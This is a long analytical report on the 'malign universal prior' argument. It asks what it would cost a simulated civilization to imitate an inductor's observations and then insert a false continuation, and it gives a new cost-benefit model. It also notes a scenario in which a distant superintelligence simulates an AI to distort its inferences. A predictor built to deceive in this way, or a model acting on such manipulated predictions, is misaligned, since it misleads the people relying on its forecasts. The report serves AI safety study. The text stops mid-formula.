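# What it would cost a civilization to manipulate the universal prior, and what it would gain

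## The universal prior and the attempt to steer it

The universal prior, which many authors call the Solomonoff prior, is a probability distribution over sequences of data, usually strings of 0s and 1s. A prior is what a reasoner believes before seeing any evidence, and this one gives more probability to strings that short computer programs can produce. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964 as a starting point for predicting any sequence, and Leonid Levin made the mathematics rigorous around 1970, as Sterkenburg relates in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026).

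The universal prior covers every program, including programs that simulate whole universes, some of which may have intelligent inhabitants. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that such inhabitants might exploit this. Suppose someone in another universe, an *inductor*, conditions the universal prior on observations and acts on the resulting predictions. Inhabitants of a simple universe could work out what the inductor has seen, arrange for their own universe to contain the same data, and add a false continuation at a moment of their choosing. The literature calls these inhabitants "consequentialists" or "simulators"; *manipulating civilization* is a plainer name. They would use matter, energy and computing time in their home universe to gain some influence over a decision made in another.

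### From programs to predictions

Take a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program, and feed it a program made by flipping a coin for each bit. A particular program p, with a length of ℓ(p) bits, turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)). The universal prior's probability for a string x is the chance that the machine prints something beginning with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

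A program is minimal if no shorter initial piece of it already prints x. This condition prevents double counting. To predict the next bit b after seeing x, the inductor divides the sum for xb by the sum for x: M(b | x) = M(xb) / M(x).

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) illustrates this with the string 0101. The numbers below are invented and rest on the simplifying assumption that only three programs print something beginning with 0101.

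| What the program prints | Length | Weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 over and over | 5 bits | 16/512 | 0 |
| 01011 over and over | 8 bits | 2/512 | 1 |
| 0101, then only 0s | 9 bits | 1/512 | 0 |

The weights add up to 19/512. Programs that continue with 0 account for 17/19 of the total, so the inductor assigns 0 a probability of about 89%. If a 0 arrives, the eight-bit program is eliminated permanently. The other two keep their weights but predict different next bits, and the inductor assigns 1 a probability of 16/17. In all learning from the universal prior, observations eliminate programs, and the remaining programs keep the relative weights set by their lengths.

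On a real machine, infinitely many programs print 0101, and some run forever without printing anything more. No procedure can identify these in every case, so nobody can compute M exactly. Sterkenburg shows that the predictions are computable only in the limit, meaning that approximations converge on them as the calculation continues, but nobody can tell how close an approximation is. An inductor is therefore either an idealization or somebody who reasons abstractly about what the universal prior would predict.

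People put up with this because the prior guarantees a limit on total prediction error. The error is measured by log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to what actually happened. If some program of 500 bits prints the true data, then the universal prior's total log loss, over all time, is at most 500 bits. This is a strong result, but it doesn't limit when the errors occur. Being confidently wrong once, at odds of a thousand to one, uses up about ten of the 500 bits, and the guarantee allows an inductor to make that error on the one prediction that mattered.

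The weights also depend on which universal machine one picks. Any such machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so for a given pair of machines the program lengths differ by at most a constant. But the constant can be arbitrarily large, and Sterkenburg stresses that changing the machine can alter a given sequence's probability by any factor. In effect, there are many universal priors, and a universe that takes a long program on one machine may take a very short one on another.

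### Two ways to predict a camera

The formula weights a program by its length, regardless of running time, so a program loses no weight even if it takes more steps than there are atoms in the galaxy. Xu points out that this is an odd notion of simplicity. A program that repeats an operation 10^100 times can be shorter than one that repeats it some particular forty-digit number of times, because 10^100 has a shorter description.

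Whole universes can be short on this measure. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells that change by one fixed rule about their neighbours, and programmers competing to write the shortest code have implemented it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu takes the smallest figure, adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square and 2 bytes for an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals, and gets 16 bytes for a universe with intelligent life and a way to get data out of it. He gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range. The weak point in the estimate is the starting pattern. A ten-cell pattern is known to grow without limit, and a twelve-cell one copies itself under a slightly different rule, but Xu is guessing that 64 well-chosen cells would lead to intelligence.

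Suppose the data come from a camera. The *intended model* is the program that predicts them by simulating the universe in which the camera exists, finding the camera and reading off its bits. It probably simulates everything from the beginning of time, since the universe began in a simpler state than the Earth is in today. Much of the program's length goes to finding the camera, because the laws of physics don't distinguish cameras from other objects. The program has to specify a spot on one planet in one period, and then a way of turning the state of the camera's hardware into 0s and 1s.

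A different program can print the same bits. It simulates another universe, whose inhabitants have worked out what the camera recorded and have reproduced it. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, names the inductor's universe Predictoria and the manipulators' universe Adversaria, and quotes a comparison by Wei Dai. In Dai's accounting, the intended model consists of the laws of physics, Predictoria's starting conditions and a pointer to the right planet. The rival consists of laws of physics, Adversaria's starting conditions and a pointer to a simulation of that planet. If both universes have the same laws, these cancel, and only the starting conditions and the pointers remain to be compared. (Dai lets the program read directly from inside the simulation. In Christiano's version the inhabitants copy the bits to some place that is easy to read.)

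Nothing else about Adversaria adds to the program's length, because its life, civilization, computers and inhabitants' decision to deceive anyone all follow from running the laws forward. This answers an objection that Xu discusses, that a predictor which is right for a while and then lies must be longer than one which is simply right. That would be true if the program had to contain an instruction to lie, but this program contains a small universe whose inhabitants think of the lie themselves.

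### The plan

The attempt to steer the universal prior begins when a long-lived civilization learns the fundamental laws of its universe and notices that they have a very short description in some model of computation. Its members can then infer that programs containing their civilization carry appreciable weight in at least some versions of the universal prior, and that their actions affect what those programs print.

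The inductor's prediction depends mathematically on the program's output, which the inhabitants' choices determine. No signal has to pass between the universes, and nobody has to run the program. Christiano has conceded that this dependence gives the inhabitants a reason to act only if the inductor's reasoning about the prior tracks their choices closely enough, and he expects many people to stop accepting the argument at this point.

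In Christiano's 2016 post, the manipulators next search the universes they care about for places where somebody uses the universal prior to make an important decision. They rank these places by the stakes and by how much weight that user's version of the prior gives to the manipulators' universe. nostalgebraist's *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) objects that this search cannot happen as described, because the universal prior is uncomputable and the manipulators, who live in a computable universe, cannot simulate anyone who really uses it. At best they can study users of some computable substitute, but practical substitutes would favour fast programs, and the program for the manipulators' universe is not fast. One commenter answered that an adviser can sway a government without building a copy of it. That seems right, though it leaves open how good an approximate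 understanding has to be.

Choosing their targets gives the manipulators an advantage that the literature calls the *anthropic update*. Wyeth had dismissed the argument because Adversaria's program, too, must single out one planet in Predictoria, and he changed his mind partly because of this update. A program that reads data from an arbitrary place in a universe will usually be reading from inside a star or a dust cloud, and the intended model needs extra bits to rule such places out. The manipulators never consider them. They divide their effort among records that feed important decisions, and among inductors whose version of the prior makes Adversaria short to describe.

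If a fraction f of all candidate records is worth influencing, ignoring the rest saves log₂(1/f) bits. Xu supposes that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a suitable version of the prior, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together, these assumptions make each remaining target 10^9 to 10^12 times more probable than it would be under an indiscriminate predictor, which saves 30 to 40 bits. Neither figure is based on a calculation, and Xu says he is unsure of the range for suitable versions, so the formula for the saving is better supported than the estimate of its size.

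Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that a program without inhabitants could make the same selection directly, by sampling from data on which important decisions depend, so there would be nobody to deceive the inductor. Christiano replied that describing "important decisions" inside a program probably takes more bits than describing a simple universe and some feature of it that its inhabitants can control. Neither has written the program, but if it were short, it would take weight away from the manipulators.

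After the manipulators pick a target, they have to reproduce what it has observed. In the toy example, a single wrong bit permanently eliminated a program. A civilization that predicts with probabilities can survive surprises, but each one lowers its weight relative to the intended model. The safest approach is an *exact replay*, a simulation of the inductor's actual history that produces the same observations.

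The inhabitants must then write the bits where a program will read them. An *output channel* is the feature of the simulated universe that the program turns into its output, and the inhabitants cannot observe which feature that is. They can rank the possible reading rules by simplicity and write to the most likely channels within their reach, using several at once if they have the resources. Xu suggests that in the Game of Life they might take control of cells near those that were alive at the start. Cohen denies that such guesses could give them any useful control, and most of his exchange with Christiano is about this.

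The last step is the *deviation*. The manipulators predict accurately until the critical moment, because accuracy keeps their weight up, and then write what serves their aims. Xu imagines an inductor deciding which program to write and run next. A distorted prediction could lead it to run code that promotes the manipulators' values, or even code that recreates them in the inductor's universe. The size of the distortion depends on the *weight ratio*, the total weight of programs that carry the manipulators' output divided by the weight of the intended model. If no other programs have weight, a ratio of 1,000 gives the false continuation a probability of 99.9%, and a ratio of 1/1,000 gives it 0.1%. When the true data arrive, the programs that printed the false continuation drop out, so each can mislead a given inductor only once.

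### Where the argument comes from

An early, related idea was to restrain a hostile AI by convincing it that it might be in a simulation built to deter unfriendly behaviour. Rolf Nelson considered this in *Things that could go wrong* (2007) and listed ways it could fail, including that the AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations. Conversely, a 2016 entry on Arbital, a reference site for AI alignment, warned that a distant superintelligence could simulate many copies of our AI and so change what the AI takes to be the most likely cause of its observations. The entry attributes this security problem to Christiano and a less general precedent to Nelson.

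Christiano's 2016 post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, connected the idea to Solomonoff's mathematics. Xu's 2020 account added worked examples and rough numbers, and Cohen's 2021 reply prompted Christiano to write a long story from the manipulators' point of view. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on the forum LessWrong, lists ten posts on the subject from 2018 to 2025; a prior that such agents can manipulate is usually called "malign". The list includes two posts from 2024, nostalgebraist's objection and David Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, which holds that a general argument about simulations reaches the same conclusion without the universal prior. Wyeth, a former sceptic, now finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument that the prior is malign, but still guesses that it is not malign in practice.

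These writers give little attention to what manipulating the prior would cost. Christiano wrote in 2016 that control over it might be "very cheap" for many civilizations, since they would have to give up only the few regions of their universe that the simplest reading rules pick out. He did not itemize the cost, which would also include the search and the simulations. In 2021 he spoke of a tiny fraction of a civilization's energies and gave the example of a billion billion years of effort, which is a tiny fraction only if the total is enormous. Xu raises the possibility that the computing would cost more than the influence is worth, but answers that the cost is roughly fixed while the targets are many, and leaves the matter as an empirical question. Wyeth lists "a pretty large amount of accessible compute" among the things Adversaria must have for the argument to work, but doesn't say how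 much. Cohen and Christiano exchanged numerical estimates, but of program lengths in bits, not of energy or computing time.

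## The rule for deciding whether the attempt pays

Discussions of the universal prior often confuse a program's length in bits with the energy a civilization uses to manipulate the prior. A longer program has less weight in the prior, while using more energy leaves the civilization with less for other things at home. To decide whether to make the attempt, the civilization needs to know both quantities and the rate at which it can trade one for the other.

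### Weight and resources

The universal prior doesn't penalize a program for its running time, but the people inside a simulated universe can't use a computer for anything else while it simulates somebody else's history. Xu draws this distinction in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. One commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* misses it, and rejects the argument partly because it treats computation as a scarce resource.

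The opposite mistake is to count a loss of weight as resources spent. If Adversaria's starting conditions took ten more bits to write down, the weight of its programs would fall by a factor of about 1,000, but its inhabitants would use no extra resources.

Under some substitutes for the universal prior, the computation a civilization does can reduce its influence on the prior as well as use up its own resources. Another commenter on Wyeth's post prefers an inductor that considers only programs up to a certain length that finish within a certain number of steps. A program that runs past the step limit gets no weight, so a civilization that spends too long thinking and simulating would have no influence. A reply points out that such a limit would usually exclude our own universe too, because simulating it takes so much computation. The inductor would then lose the intended model along with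 the manipulators.

Even in the ordinary universal prior, resources can increase a civilization's weight. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes a comparison by Wei Dai in which Adversaria runs a trillion simulations of Predictoria, each with roughly the weight of the real planet. That would give the simulations an advantage of about 40 bits. Dai argues from this that it hardly matters if many civilizations never make the attempt, since those that do can run so many simulations.

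I don't think running more simulations can help that much. A program has to specify which simulation it reads, and picking one out of a trillion equally accessible ones takes about 40 bits. However many simulations Adversaria contains, the programs that read data out of it cannot together have more weight in the universal prior than Adversaria itself. Extra simulations help only by filling more of the places that a program might read.

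 A reply beneath Wyeth's post makes a similar complaint, that running a trillion simulations does not multiply a civilization's weight by a trillion.

### From weight to share

The weight ratio r is A/I, where A is the weight of the programs carrying the manipulators' output and I is the weight of the intended model. If no other program still fits the data, the inductor gives the false continuation a probability of A/(A + I). Dividing top and bottom by I gives the manipulators' share of the prediction:

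share = r / (1 + r)

In his 2021 exchange with Cohen, Christiano gave an example in which the manipulators start with 1,000 times the weight of the intended model. Losing one bit halves their weight but lowers their share only from 99.9% to 99.8%. The same loss cuts the share from 50% to 33% when the two weights are equal (r = 1), and roughly in half when r = 1/1,000.

This helps with an earlier disagreement about how much 10 bits matter. Christiano wrote in 2016 that a strategy a civilization adopts with probability 1/1,000 adds only 10 bits to the description, which he thought significant but not a huge deal. Cohen agreed that 10 bits is small beside the full description of a world like ours, but warned against treating it as negligible, because the outcome depends on the difference in length between two descriptions. Manipulators with a 30-bit lead can lose 10 bits and still hold 99.9999%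 of the prediction. With a 5-bit lead, the same loss takes them from 97% to 3%.

### Acting only some of the time

A civilization that is far ahead gains little from extra weight, so it can give some up to save resources. Christiano proposed leaving the attempt to chance. If the civilization acts with probability 1%, the resources it expects to use fall a hundredfold. Its weight also falls a hundredfold, a loss of log₂ 100, or about 7 bits. With r = 1,000, the share drops from 99.9% to 90.9%. Christiano doubted that a civilization would really waste those 7 bits, and offered the figure to show how few resources an attempt could take.

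Cohen objected that this reduces the benefit along with the cost. If a $100 pair of shoes is too expensive for him, he can buy them with probability 1%. The expected price is then $1, but he has only a 1% chance of getting the shoes. He didn't see how randomizing between two policies could be worth more than the better of the two.

Christiano replied that influence is not proportional to weight. The inductor's prediction is one sum of weights divided by another, and the manipulators' programs appear in both. When the manipulators act less often, both sums shrink, so their quotient may barely change. A civilization with a lead of X bits can act with probability 2^(−X) and still control half of the prediction. Christiano concluded that anyone who expects the intended model to win despite such a lead has to explain why the manipulators wouldn't act even that rarely.

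The share formula shows when each of them is right. If r is well below 1, the share is approximately r, so acting 1% of the time leaves about 1% of the influence, as with the shoes. If r is very large, acting that rarely still leaves most of the influence. The shoe analogy therefore fits a civilization that is behind in the prior, but not one that is far ahead.

The saving also depends on the civilization's source of randomness. In the version of the prior that Cohen describes, a program receives random bits as it runs, and the prior averages over them. A civilization whose history depends on those bits can act in 1% of its possible histories, using the full resources in each of them. A fully deterministic universe has no random bits to average over. If its inhabitants consult the digits of π, they get the same answer every time the program runs. Chance can then reduce the number of attempts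 only across many civilizations in different universes, each with its own answer.

Cohen's estimates include a probability of this kind. He guessed that it takes 15 bits to specify that a civilization decides to imitate important data, with a range of 8 to 35, and another 5 bits to specify that it deviates. He chose 5 bits because he thought that 31 out of 32 civilizations controlling their output would do so to survive, believing that a wrong bit would end the simulation they live in. Together, the guesses mean that about one civilization in a million makes the attempt. Christiano found this surprisingly low but not indefensible, and said that it depended on how many resources the influence required. An attempt that required fewer resources would therefore take fewer than 20 bits to specify.

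Rival universes could also waste less effort competing with each other if each acted only with some probability. Xu imagines 100 universes with equal influence and different aims, each acting with probability 1%. Suppose each has a weight ratio of 1,000. If all of them act for certain, each gets about 1% of the prediction and spends the full amount of resources. If each acts with probability 1%, each still gets about 1% but spends a hundredth of the resources in expectation. But a universe that acted for certain while the others kept to 1% would get about half of the prediction. Xu expects the universes not to defect in this way, and Christiano thinks they would probably make bargains early in their histories. Wyeth is less confident, because inhabitants of computable universes may find it hard to reason about one another.

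### A model of the decision

None of these writers gives a formula for weighing the share against the resources required. The simple model below is new to this report.

Let V be what complete control of the prediction is worth to the civilization, and C the full cost of acting, in the same units. Let p be the probability that it acts, and r the weight ratio it would have if it acted for certain. Its actual weight ratio is then pr, and its expected net gain is

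V · pr/(1 + pr) − pC.

Raising p slightly adds Vr/(1 + pr)² to the expected benefit and C to the expected cost. The added benefit is greatest at p = 0, where it equals rV, and falls from there. If rV is less than C, the first small step already loses, and so does every later one. The civilization should therefore make the attempt only if

rV > C.

When this entry condition holds, the civilization should raise p until the added benefit equals C. Solving for p gives

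p = (√(rV/C) − 1) / r,

or p = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Below that cap, the net gain at the best p is V(1 − 1/√(rV/C))².

If r = 1,000 and V/C = 10, then rV/C is 10,000, its square root is 100, and the best p is 99/1,000, or about 0.1. The share is then 99/100. Compared with p = 1, the civilization gives up less than one percentage point of influence and avoids nine tenths of the expected expense.

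| Weight ratio r | V/C | Best p | Share at best p | Net gain at best p | Net gain if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.099 | 99% | 9.80 C | 8.99 C |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 90% | 0.08 C | −0.90 C |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 50% | 4.00 C | 4.00 C |
| 1/1,000 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 | −0.99 C |

In the second row, the decision is worth a tenth of the cost of influencing it, but the attempt is still worthwhile. A civilization that had to choose between acting for certain and not acting would need V to be slightly more than C. One that can randomize needs only V > C/r, a threshold about a thousand times lower when r is 1,000. In the last row, the civilization is behind in the prior and should not make the attempt, even though the decision is worth ten times the cost.

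The entry condition also shows how the two kinds of cost trade off. In logarithms, it requires log₂ r > log₂(C/V), so each extra bit of lead doubles the cost that a given prize can justify. With a 20-bit lead, a decision worth about a millionth of the full cost is enough to justify the attempt, while with a 20-bit deficit the decision has to be worth about a million times the cost.

### One-off costs and costs per target

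C combines expenses that behave differently. The civilization pays once to search for inductors, to learn which versions of the prior they use and to work out how a program might read its own universe. Call this F. For each target, it then pays to reproduce the observations and transmit them. Call that k. With n targets, the average cost per target is k + F/n, and the entry condition becomes rV > k + F/n, where V is now the value of one target. With enough targets, the search and the theory almost vanish from the calculation. (Each extra target may also lower r for the others, since the civilization has to spread its weight among them.)

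Xu relies on this when he answers the objection about how much computing the attempt requires, but he adds that the answer is weaker if the way other universes use the prior is very sensitive to precise historical data. Each target would then need its own detailed simulation, and the computing for that counts toward k, which does not shrink as n grows.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes another resource requirement that grows with the scale of the attempt. In its scenario, alien civilizations devote a percentage of their resources to guessing an inductor's data and building their own inductors that receive the same data. The inductor they target takes account of being a physical object, so it has to consider that it may be one of the copies. If influence grows in proportion to the number of copies, then r is proportional to C, and randomizing saves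 nothing extra, because building a tenth as many copies has the same effect as acting a tenth of the time.

Randomizing saves only what the civilization has not yet spent. It needs estimates of r, V and k to choose p well, and producing those estimates may be a large part of F. Suppose it spends all of F before randomizing. With r = 1,000 and V = 10k, each target brings a net gain of 9.8k, so the civilization would need about 102,000 targets to recover an F of a million k.

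A civilization could instead make the random choice before starting the research, using a rough guess at p. When r is large, a rough guess is good enough. In the first row of the table, acting with probability 1% or 100% instead of the ideal 10% loses less than a tenth of the net gain. But if the civilization doesn't yet know whether r is large, it can't assume a rough guess will be good enough.

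### What the model assumes

The model has only two contenders for the prediction. Christiano acknowledged that his calculation could fail if other manipulators competed for the same data, or if some other program had much more weight than the intended model. Suppose other programs that predict the truth have q times the weight of the intended model. The share becomes pr/(1 + q + pr), and the entry condition rV > (1 + q)C. If Cohen's proposed program for sampling important data exists and has 999 times the weight of the intended model, the prize must be 1,000 times larger for the attempt to be worthwhile.

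In the model, the benefit rises in proportion to the share, but in real decisions it may not. An inductor choosing between two actions might switch as soon as the false continuation reaches 50%. The manipulators would then want pr just above 1, and further weight would gain them nothing. If the inductor switched only at 99.99%, a civilization with r = 1,000 could not reach the threshold even if it were certain to act.

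V also has to be positive, which requires the civilization to care about events in universes it will never see. Wyeth suspects that caring about this enough to act on it is a philosophical mistake. One commenter on his post suggests that the inductor could remove the incentive by refusing to do what simulators want, on the grounds that they simulate only those who would give in. If the manipulators foresaw the refusal, V would be zero and they would save their resources. Another commenter answers that an agent can't set its beliefs aside, because it needs them to choose any action, and manipulated beliefs look to it like ordinary ones. Refusal seems workable for an inductor that can recognize the manipulation, but recognizing it is difficult.

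The manipulators must also know roughly what r and V are. nostalgebraist doubts that they could learn enough about users of an uncomputable prior. A reply to *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* says that algorithms for the same problem nearly always vary widely in efficiency, so understanding the prior well enough to influence it could take much less computing power than using it. This makes rough estimates of r and V plausible, but it doesn't show how much computing power they would take.

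Above all, as Christiano concedes, the inductor's beliefs have to track the civilization's policy. He suggests they could if the civilization committed early enough for the inductor to reason about the commitment, or if it were predictable. The inductor might also be able to simulate the civilization using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that use the same device. Christiano thinks the most robust case is an inductor that simulates only the early history of civilizations to see whether they make such commitments. A civilization in one of those simulations would have an ordinary causal reason to commit.

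To allow for imperfect tracking, suppose the inductor's beliefs respond to the civilization's actual policy with probability t and otherwise don't depend on it. The expected prize falls from V to tV, and the entry condition becomes trV > C. With r = 1,000 and V/C = 10, the attempt is worthwhile only if t is greater than one in 10,000.

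## What it costs to find decisions worth influencing

Most of the one-off cost F comes from surveying inductors in other universes. Before a manipulating civilization can influence a decision there, it has to learn what kinds of inductor exist, which version of the universal prior each kind uses, and what they use it to decide. The civilization can't observe other universes directly, so it has to simulate them or reason about them.

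### Christiano's survey

Christiano described such a survey in a 2021 story. A civilization discovers that its physics is equivalent to a Turing machine with 22 states. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of rules, and with 22 states the table is very short. The civilization's own computer science uses a different model, but its historians have simulated astronomical numbers of other civilizations and know that perhaps one in a million uses Turing machines. Inductors in those civilizations would give the manipulators' universe a lot of weight.

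The manipulators simulate a random sample of civilizations and identify the data to which each one applies the universal prior. They then reweight the sample by how much weight each civilization's version of the prior gives to the manipulators' universe, and by how much the manipulators value corrupting the prediction. The result is a list of records to imitate. The simulations also show how each civilization connects the prior to its sensors, which the manipulators need to know to produce data in the right format.

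With enough computing power, the manipulators could do this literally by simulating universes and discarding those that fail the test (rejection sampling). Christiano thinks that would probably be intractable, and that the survey would instead be a scientific project lasting billions of years.

The reweighting is a problem for random sampling because weight in the prior changes exponentially with program length. Suppose one version of the prior is a thousand times rarer than another but describes the manipulators' universe in ten fewer bits. Each inductor using the rare version then counts 1,024 times as much, so the two groups matter about equally, but a modest sample would probably contain no inductors from the rare group. This effect is limited, because once the manipulators determine nearly all of an inductor's prediction, an even shorter description gains them almost nothing.

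### How many draws it takes

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the only published frequencies, which are guesses used to estimate an anthropic update of 30 to 40 bits. The guesses are that one universe in a million to a billion uses a suitable version of the prior, and that one decision in a thousand is important. If the two are independent, a naive survey needs 10^9 to 10^12 draws, on average, to find one decision worth influencing.

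If a fraction f of the candidates is worth influencing, finding one by blind sampling takes 1/f draws on average. The anthropic update is log₂(1/f) bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of draws needed.

A civilization may also need more draws than the average. With f = 10^−9, it has a 37% chance of finding nothing in a billion draws. To estimate the frequency of suitable decisions to within about 10%, it needs around a hundred hits, or 10^11 to 10^14 draws.

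Xu's frequencies also leave out the early stages of the search. He notes in the same post that many programs don't simulate universes, many universes have no observers, and some observers never invent the universal prior. Nobody has estimated those fractions. He guesses 16 bytes for a universe with intelligent life, and there are about 3 × 10^38 strings of that length. A civilization that tried them one by one would spend nearly all its effort on programs that do nothing interesting.

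### Making the survey cheaper

A sensible civilization would check whether the inductor used the right version of the prior before simulating each decision in full. It could run a coarse model of each candidate civilization's intellectual history and reject the unsuitable ones early.

Let b be the cost of examining one decision in detail, and a the cost of a coarse check on the civilization that makes it. If a fraction v of civilizations uses a suitable version and a fraction d of decisions is important, the naive cost per hit is b/(vd). Checking the version first reduces this to

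(a/v + b) / d,

because the manipulators now make 1/v coarse checks for every detailed examination. The table takes v and d from Xu. The other figures are invented: a coarse check costs a ten-thousandth of a detailed examination, and the error rate and the number of decisions per civilization are round numbers.

| Method | Cost per hit if v is one in a million | Cost per hit if v is one in a billion |
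|---|---|---|
| Examine every decision in detail | 10^9 b | 10^12 b |
| Coarse check first | 101,000 b | 100 million b |
| Coarse check that wrongly passes 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 million b | 1.1 billion b |
| Accurate check, then 1,000 decisions from each suitable civilization | 1,100 b | 101,000 b |

The third row shows why accuracy matters. When only one civilization in a million is suitable, a check that wrongly passes one in a thousand lets through a thousand unsuitable civilizations for each suitable one. Wrongly rejecting suitable civilizations matters less, because a check that misses half of them only doubles the cost per hit. The last row has the lowest cost because the manipulators find one suitable civilization and then study many of its decisions.

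How much simulation the manipulators can avoid depends on whether a coarse model can predict which version of the prior a civilization will adopt. Christiano's manipulators regard Turing machines as a by-product of the way computer science develops and fits into a society. A theory of that development could replace most of the simulations if it follows regular patterns, but if it depends on accidents, such as which of two mathematicians published first, the manipulators would have to simulate the history.

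General theory has another advantage, which is that the effort of developing it can be spread over many targets. Xu calls the computing for the survey a relatively fixed cost. That is true of a theory, which takes the same effort whether the manipulators apply it to one target or a trillion, so it belongs in F in the last section's entry condition, rV > k + F/n. It isn't true of a search that finds targets one at a time, because each new target takes another 1/f draws. The computing for those draws belongs in k, and adding targets doesn't reduce the amount needed for each one.

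Christiano's story also suggests that a civilization might do part of the survey anyway, out of curiosity or for some other purpose. The manipulators' historians simulated other civilizations before anyone knew that the laws of physics were so short. If a civilization would do that work regardless, only the additional research counts toward the resources needed to manipulate the prior.

### The disagreement in 2018

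Christiano had said that the computations did not take very many resources in total, and that the manipulators could do them once and broadcast the results through many output channels. X4vier, a LessWrong user whose June 2018 objections appear in the *Malign Prior Arguments* index, replied that predicting the inductor's data was only part of the job. The manipulators would also have to simulate all kinds of universes to find the ones they cared about and the places where inductors make momentous decisions. They might even need to simulate their own universe to choose output channels. X4vier thought they might prefer to use the computers for things they valued directly, such as simulating happy copies of themselves.

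Christiano conceded that the question was somewhat complicated and that he had not argued the point in his 2016 post. In his first answer he had considered only the part of the simulation that runs in real time, which he now said was the wrong thing to imagine. He still thought the survey was easy enough, and expected that more resources would be needed for predictions that benefit from an exact historical simulation of the inductor.

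He also pointed out that not every civilization needs to be able to do the survey. If it is too hard in 90% of universes, civilizations in the remaining 10% can still do it, at a loss of little more than three bits. Civilizations in the largest universes could survey the small ones, provided that some of their inhabitants cared what happened there. This seems right, but it assumes that somebody can do the survey. Neither of them estimated the resources it would take.

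### A survey that contains the surveyors

nostalgebraist's objection in 2024 was that the survey may be impossible at any price. Since the manipulators cannot simulate anyone who uses the universal prior itself, they can survey only inductors that use a computable approximation.

Suppose the manipulators simulate one of these inductors. To resemble the universal prior, the inductor's procedure has to run a large collection of programs, and the manipulators can influence it only if that collection includes the program for their own universe. Their simulation of the inductor's universe then contains a simulation of their own universe, in which a copy of them is running the same simulation.

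Each time round the loop, the computers do a lot of irrelevant work, simulating galaxies that have nothing to do with the inductor and running all the other programs in its collection. If this slows each copy by a factor of a million, the manipulators must wait a million years to see one year of their copy's history, and a trillion years to see one year of the copy inside that.

The delay is a serious problem because manipulators who simulate the inductor's procedure step by step see it read their message too late to change what the message says. Suppose the inductor reads the message at step t of the manipulators' program. Its procedure must carry out at least t steps to get that far, so the manipulators' simulation must too. They can't start the simulation at step 0, because life has to evolve first, so they see the inductor reading the message only after step t.

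nostalgebraist allows that the manipulators might get round part of this. They could guess, for example, that an inductor will keep using an output channel it has used before. Deciding what to write there would be harder, since they would have to forecast the inductor's world far beyond the point their simulation had reached.

The other part of the objection is that practical approximations of the universal prior favour fast programs, and the program for a universe full of irrelevant galaxies is very slow. nostalgebraist concludes that the manipulators can't reason about the universal prior well enough to use their influence over it, and have no influence over the practical approximations they can reason about.

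### What computer science says about simulating oneself

Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, examines such loops formally. He considers a universe that changes in discrete steps according to a computable rule and contains a computer whose memory can grow without limit. The computer simulates a universe if it halts with its memory holding a complete description of that universe at some chosen moment. Wolpert proves that such a computer can simulate the universe that contains it, including itself. The proof uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, which lets a program obtain its own code and compute with it. An endless regress of copies therefore doesn't rule out self-simulation.

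He also proves that the computer can't finish simulating a moment until after that moment has passed. If it finished by then, its memory at that moment would hold a complete description of the universe, including the memory itself and at least one bit about the world outside it, so the memory would have to be longer than itself.

This confirms nostalgebraist's claim that nobody can catch up with themselves by exact simulation. In one of Wolpert's examples, a computer stores a record of its surroundings, counts until a chosen moment has passed, and only then works out what the surroundings were doing at that moment. It has simulated its own universe, but only after the fact, so the result may be of little use to a civilization that wants to plan.

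How late the answer comes is an open question. Wolpert asks how small the ratio of computing time to simulated time can be and how it depends on the laws of physics, but he has no formula, so the slowdown factor of a million above is only an illustration.

He also shows that no algorithm can decide, for every universe, whether it can simulate a different universe that can simulate it in return. A survey therefore can't have a perfect filter for detecting such loops before running them, but it could have one that recognizes many common cases and leaves the rest undecided.

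Wolpert's delay applies to complete descriptions, so it doesn't stop anyone from predicting a particular fact about the future, as astronomers do with eclipses. The manipulators need to answer their questions without completing the loop, but those questions don't include the position of every atom in their own universe when the inductor reads their message.

### Ways round the loop

The manipulators can do a large part of the survey without simulating themselves, because what an inductor observes before it first consults the prior cannot depend on the prior's predictions. They can simulate the inductor's history up to that point and then supply a prediction of their own. By running the rest once with a true prediction and once with a false one, they can see how the decision changes. This would work even if the inductor had a device that no computer can imitate, as long as the rest of its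 universe is computable.

The civilization can't learn this way what the inductor would actually predict, because that depends on the civilization's own weight and on every other program's. It could estimate those weights by comparing the programs' lengths, without running them. But if the inductor has consulted the prior before, its history may also depend on the weights, because its earlier predictions may have shaped what happened later. An inductor's first decisions are therefore easier to survey than its later ones.

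One commenter on nostalgebraist's post suggested assuming, as a simplification, that the manipulators approximate the universal prior well. nostalgebraist replied that such simplifications are not always safe, because in some problems a small error changes the whole character of the solution. For example, friction matters in a very thin layer of air at the surface of a wing, and a theory that ignores it gets the forces on the wing badly wrong, however thin the layer is. The loop might be such a problem, because each approximation contains another, possibly coarser, and the errors could build up.

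The commenter agreed that the argument for manipulation would fail if the loop were like that, but thought it probably wasn't, because rougher models often suffice at deeper levels. For example, a chess program has to account for an opponent who is considering the program's own moves. It can cut this short by treating both sides as playing at random beyond a certain depth, and still play well.

A simple model makes the disagreement more precise. Suppose each level adds an error e of its own and passes on L times the error from the level below. The total error is

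e + Le + L²e + …

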